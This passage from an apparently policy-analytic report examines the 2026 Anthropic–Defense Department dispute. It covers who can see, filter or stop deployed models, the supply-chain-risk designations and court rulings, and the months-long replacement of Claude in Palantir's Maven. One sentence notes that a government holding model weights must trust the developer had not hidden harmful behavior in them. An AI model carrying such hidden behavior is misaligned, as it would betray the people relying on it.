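| Read the logs | No (documented) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; probably yes | Unknown; probably only their own chats |
| Change the filters | No (documented) | Yes (claimed) | Unknown; probably yes for built-in filters | Yes (claimed by AWS) | Unknown; probably no |
| Replace the weights | No (documented) | Unknown; probably only with government approval | Yes, with government approval (claimed) | Yes, by deciding which models go in (documented) | Unknown; probably no |
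| Shut the service down | No (documented) | Unknown | Unknown; probably yes | Yes (documented) | Unknown; probably no |

Of the powers to see, change or stop a model, the government's power to stop using it is the least controversial. Lin wrote in her March decision, *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, that everyone involved, including Anthropic, agreed that the department could stop using Claude.

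The cloud companies may have more practical power than the developers, but the least is known about them. Amazon and Microsoft employees run the machines, so they could probably stop a service within minutes. The court case didn't settle what these employees can see while a model is running. An official worried about outside interference therefore has at least as much reason to examine the cloud company's contract as the developer's.

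### How much control a developer should have

The government opposes any outside control on the grounds that military decisions belong to commanders, who answer to elected leaders. An officer may have only minutes to act and can't wait for an executive in San Francisco to approve an exception. A veto does harm even if it is never used, because planners can't rely on a tool that its maker might withdraw. Thayer (2026) made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration. He thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

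Security is another argument for keeping developers out. If Anthropic could log in to shut down Claude, a spy who stole an employee's password might be able to do the same. A remote off switch would also require some connection across the air gap.

The weakness of this position is that the department would be the only judge of its own use of the model. Inspectors general and congressional committees can investigate, but they may not know there is anything to look for. Journalists and the public are also unlikely to find out what happens on a secret network.

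Anthropic's arrangement keeps the company out of operations but sets limits in advance. In an email to Michael, Amodei defended the limits by saying that Anthropic knew its models' failure modes, not that it knew better than the military how to fight. This is a good reason to listen to a developer on reliability, since a model that invents facts could get someone killed. It is less convincing on surveillance, where Anthropic objects partly because it thinks existing law is too weak. Changing the law is normally Congress's job, though Anthropic is free to decline work it finds wrong. In practice, the limits depend on the honesty of customers the company can't observe.

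OpenAI's arrangement would deal with that problem if its staff can see enough, because people who know a model well might catch a dangerous fault that military reviewers would miss. But the department's objection to an operational veto applies more strongly to OpenAI than to Anthropic. If OpenAI runs filters that can block a request, it can stop Claude's replacement from answering in the middle of an operation, which Anthropic could never do to Claude. National Law Review pointed out that under the appeals court's reasoning, the government could designate any supplier that can cut off access or push an update.

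The department accepted OpenAI's terms anyway, so it may have objected to Anthropic's conduct or the specific limits Anthropic set, rather than to outside control in general. It may also have expected to overrule OpenAI's filters when it needed to, which would leave OpenAI with little more power than Anthropic had.

A government office outside the chain of command could do some of this monitoring instead. Claude Gov already records risk scores, so an inspector general with cleared staff could check the highest-scoring prompts and look for patterns across many users. No company would see the prompts, and no one outside the government could interrupt an operation. The office would still need developers' help to interpret what it found, and enough independence to report misuse by the people who run the system.

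## Replacing one company's model with another's

The Defense Department took about seven months to stop using Claude, which it had built into much of its classified work. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the change on 27 February 2026. The department said about 90% of the work had moved to other companies' models by 10 September, and on 5 October it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. Because Claude kept running for most of that time, the case is good evidence of how long a planned replacement takes but not of what would happen if a model suddenly became unavailable.

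### How the talks failed

Anthropic says it has supported the American military since June 2024 (*Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*). The appeals court in Washington also put the start of military use in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But Anthropic later told the same court that the Department of War began using Claude in March 2025, under a usage policy for government customers (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The earlier use may have come through contractors such as Palantir. Military users therefore had between 11 and 20 months to get used to Claude by February 2026.

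The dispute began in September 2025, when the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he told CBS News, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

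If the law already barred both uses, Anthropic's limits should have made little difference to the department. An anonymous source's account in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) may explain why they mattered. The source said Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth announced the designation, and that the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. The government can often buy such data lawfully, so a ban on mass surveillance could rule out more than the law does. The proposed text is not public.

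On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth gave his department six months to comply. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the department had to replace Claude during a war.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that let the government exclude a company's products from defense contracts. One, in Title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

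The department announced the designation on 5 March, "effective immediately" (Fortune, 2026). According to a court brief by Anthropic (2026), Hegseth's written determination under the Supply Chain Security Act was dated 3 March, but the company didn't receive it until 19 March. By then it had sued in California and Washington.

The early rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Lin in California temporarily blocked the Title 10 designation. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. According to Krumins and Ligon, Anthropic had pointed out that the department was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it. This requirement weakens the claim that Claude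 was an urgent danger, but it also suggests that officials considered an abrupt removal worse than a few more months of the risk.

The final rulings also differed. On 27 August Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, struck down the Title 10 designation. Lin called the record behind the government's actions "slim" and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but thought this law didn't require one. The majority also treated the department's failure to follow the required procedures before the designation as harmless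 error.

On 18 November the government urged the full appeals court to refuse Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse noted that the request was still pending two days later. No later decision is public, so as of December 2026 the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act appears to remain in force, as does Lin's permanent injunction against the other designation.

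Winning the appeal wouldn't bring Anthropic's Claude back to classified networks, because the department is free to stop using any product. The appeal matters more to contractors. The department has asked some of them to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, though Mondaq notes that a contractor has no duty to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells it to in writing. Many stopped using Claude without waiting for that instruction. J2 Ventures, an investor in defense start-ups, said ten of its companies had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

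### What has to change besides the weights

The best-known system that used Claude is Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence. Analysts use Maven to find satellite images and drone footage, which then went to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials often used the system to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. These details come from a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such models are "not just plug and play".

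There is no detailed public account of how Palantir replaced Claude, but an invented example illustrates the work. Suppose an officer clicks a button in Maven to get a one-page brief on activity at a foreign port. The button sends the model a stored prompt, several hundred words long, with instructions about headings, length and how to express uncertainty. Engineers adjusted the wording until Claude produced suitable briefs. With the same prompt, another model might write two pages or leave out the uncertainty, so the engineers would have to adjust the prompt again.

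The model may also depend on connected tools. To find recent pictures of the port, it sends an image search program the coordinates and dates in a fixed format. A new model may make different mistakes in these requests, or search ten times when one search would do. Engineers have to check every connection, along with any program that reads the model's answers. If the agency fine-tuned the old model, it also has to repeat that training on the new one.

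Old test results are little help, because Claude's scores don't reveal how often Grok will misread an image report. If Maven had 200 stored prompts, and analysts checked 50 answers to each at two minutes apiece, the checking alone would take:

200 prompts × 50 answers × 2 minutes = 20,000 minutes ≈ 333 hours

That is about eight weeks of work for one person, or less than two weeks for a team of five. Officials must also approve the new model for use on the classified network. Approval may take longer if the model runs in a different company's cloud, because reviewers then have to examine a new route for the data. OpenAI's agreement to sell its models through Amazon may have helped with approval, since Claude's classified users already relied heavily on Amazon's cloud.

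Users' habits are harder to transfer. An analyst who has worked with Claude for a year has learned which answers need checking. If Claude usually flagged unclear photographs and its successor tends to guess, the analyst may trust those guesses. Training courses can help, but much of this knowledge comes from practice.

### When Maven moved, and what its users thought

Michael told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on 8 June that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. If Maven was part of those tests, it probably moved in June or July.

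The BBC's sources contradict Michael. Several people familiar with the matter said the department was still using Claude in the last days of September, including for operations against Iran, and multiple sources said Claude was part of Maven. Both accounts could be partly right if Palantir had made ChatGPT and Grok available to everyone on Maven but left Claude running for some users. The BBC's account is more convincing on whether Claude was still running, because the BBC had several sources, including contractors who work closely with the Pentagon on AI, while Michael was defending a project that had already missed its deadline.

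The favorable verdict on the new models also comes from Michael, who said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them", as Vincent reported. He gave no test scores and didn't say how many users he meant. He also didn't say which version of Claude they were comparing with the newer ChatGPT, so they may simply have preferred a new model to an old one. Grok's speed could come from the model itself or from having more processors for each user.

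Other people were less enthusiastic. A former senior defense official told the BBC that there was concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools when Hegseth gave the order. Others said military users considered Claude critical for sorting through large amounts of data. Most spoke anonymously, and they gave no measurements either.

### How long the replacement took

The figures in the table start from Hegseth's announcement on 27 February. Starting from the formal determination on 3 March would reduce each later figure by four days.

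| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal determination | 4 |
| 1 May | Department announces agreements with eight companies | 63 |
| 8 June | Replacement models still in testing | 101 |
| 27 August | Original six-month deadline | 181 |
| 10 September | Michael estimates that 90% has moved | 195 |
| 30 September | Later deadline | 215 |
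| 5 October | Department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products | 220 |

The department gave the BBC and MeriTalk the same statement confirming the final step (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). It finished at most 39 days after the original deadline, and the reason for the delay is unclear.

Nobody has explained what the 90% refers to. It could be a share of systems, users or requests. If nine small systems had switched models and one large one had not, 90% of the systems would have switched, but most users might still depend on Claude. That could explain why people told the BBC in the autumn that Claude was still widely used.

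The department was more dependent on Claude than it wanted to be. It had the authority to order the change, the money to pay for it and other companies eager for the work, but it still needed more than six months. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". That may well describe Maven, where an approved model in another company's cloud would have been of little use until engineers connected it. It can't be literally true of the whole department, because Microsoft had permission to offer OpenAI's models on classified networks from early 2025.

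Claude remained available while engineers tested its replacements, so the time they took to replace it doesn't measure how much harm a sudden loss would have caused. An analyst whose new tool failed could often go back to Claude. Anthropic also promised to help with a smooth transition, and it had no way to switch off a model behind the air gap. If Claude had suddenly become unavailable, the department might have replaced it faster out of urgency, but its analysts would have had to work without a familiar tool in the meantime.

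### Several suppliers

The department's own answer is to use several companies' models at once. In May it signed agreements for Impact Levels 6 and 7 with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It said it was building a system to prevent "vendor lock-in", where a customer can't leave a supplier without great cost (Edwards). Michael's point that a sole supplier may fall behind its competitors would hold even without the dispute.

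The eight companies don't supply eight interchangeable models, however. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, develop leading models. Oracle mainly supplies cloud services, and Nvidia is best known for chips. A second model protects Maven only if engineers have already connected and tested it. In the earlier example, checking one new model took 333 hours. If three developers each released a new version every 60 days, checking them all would take about 6,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for three people.

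Several suppliers can also fail together. If each of three had a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing all three would be:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

In practice some of the reasons would be related. Models from different developers may run in the same Amazon region or need the same Nvidia chips, and the developers may object to the same orders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the day of the designation that he shared Anthropic's red lines. The department would no longer depend on any single developer, but it would still depend on the AI industry for all its new models and on the cloud companies to run them.

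### Weights that the government keeps

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. The government could keep its own copy, adapt it and run it for as long as it had working machines, usually without further permission from the developer. Defense Llama, which Scale AI made from Meta's open-weight Llama 3, is already available on classified networks. Reflection, one of the eight companies, turned to developing open-weight models in 2025.

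If the government had its own copy of a model, it could choose when to replace it. The developer could still stop publishing new versions, though, and the government's copy would gradually fall behind newer models. The best open-weight models have usually been weaker than the best closed ones, which matters more for difficult analysis than for routine summaries. Government staff or contractors would also have to do the tuning, testing and repairs that a commercial developer normally helps with. The government would still have to trust that the model's developer had not hidden harmful behavior in it.

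This approach would leave the government dependent on outside companies for chips, spare parts and better models. If the government ran the model in Amazon's or Microsoft's classified cloud, it would also depend on that company every day.

### Guaranteed support

A contract could instead require a developer to keep supporting its model after a dispute. It might let the department keep using the installed version for a fixed period, with help from the developer's cleared staff. It might also require the developer to leave a copy of the weights with a neutral third party, who would release it if the developer went bankrupt. Thayer, who sided with the government, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that the department must be able to make demands of a supplier whose AI is essential to its missions.

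Anthropic's case suggests that the period should be about a year, since six months was too short and a year would have covered the 220 days with some room for delay. Developers might accept such a clause fairly easily, because leaving an old copy in place requires little of them. They would probably resist promising to deliver new models to a customer whose use of them they opposed.

Courts are also slow to enforce such promises. The appeals court expedited Anthropic's case but still ruled 200 days after the company filed suit. The department could have replaced most of its models in that time. Even with a clear contractual guarantee, the department would therefore still depend on the developer's cooperation for repairs and new versions.

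The right to keep using the installed version looks like the best protection for the first year, since it needs no new engineering and the air gap already keeps the developer from switching the model off. To get a better model after that, the department also needs at least one other developer whose model already works in Maven. An open-weight model would be a useful reserve if the commercial suppliers all refused the same work.
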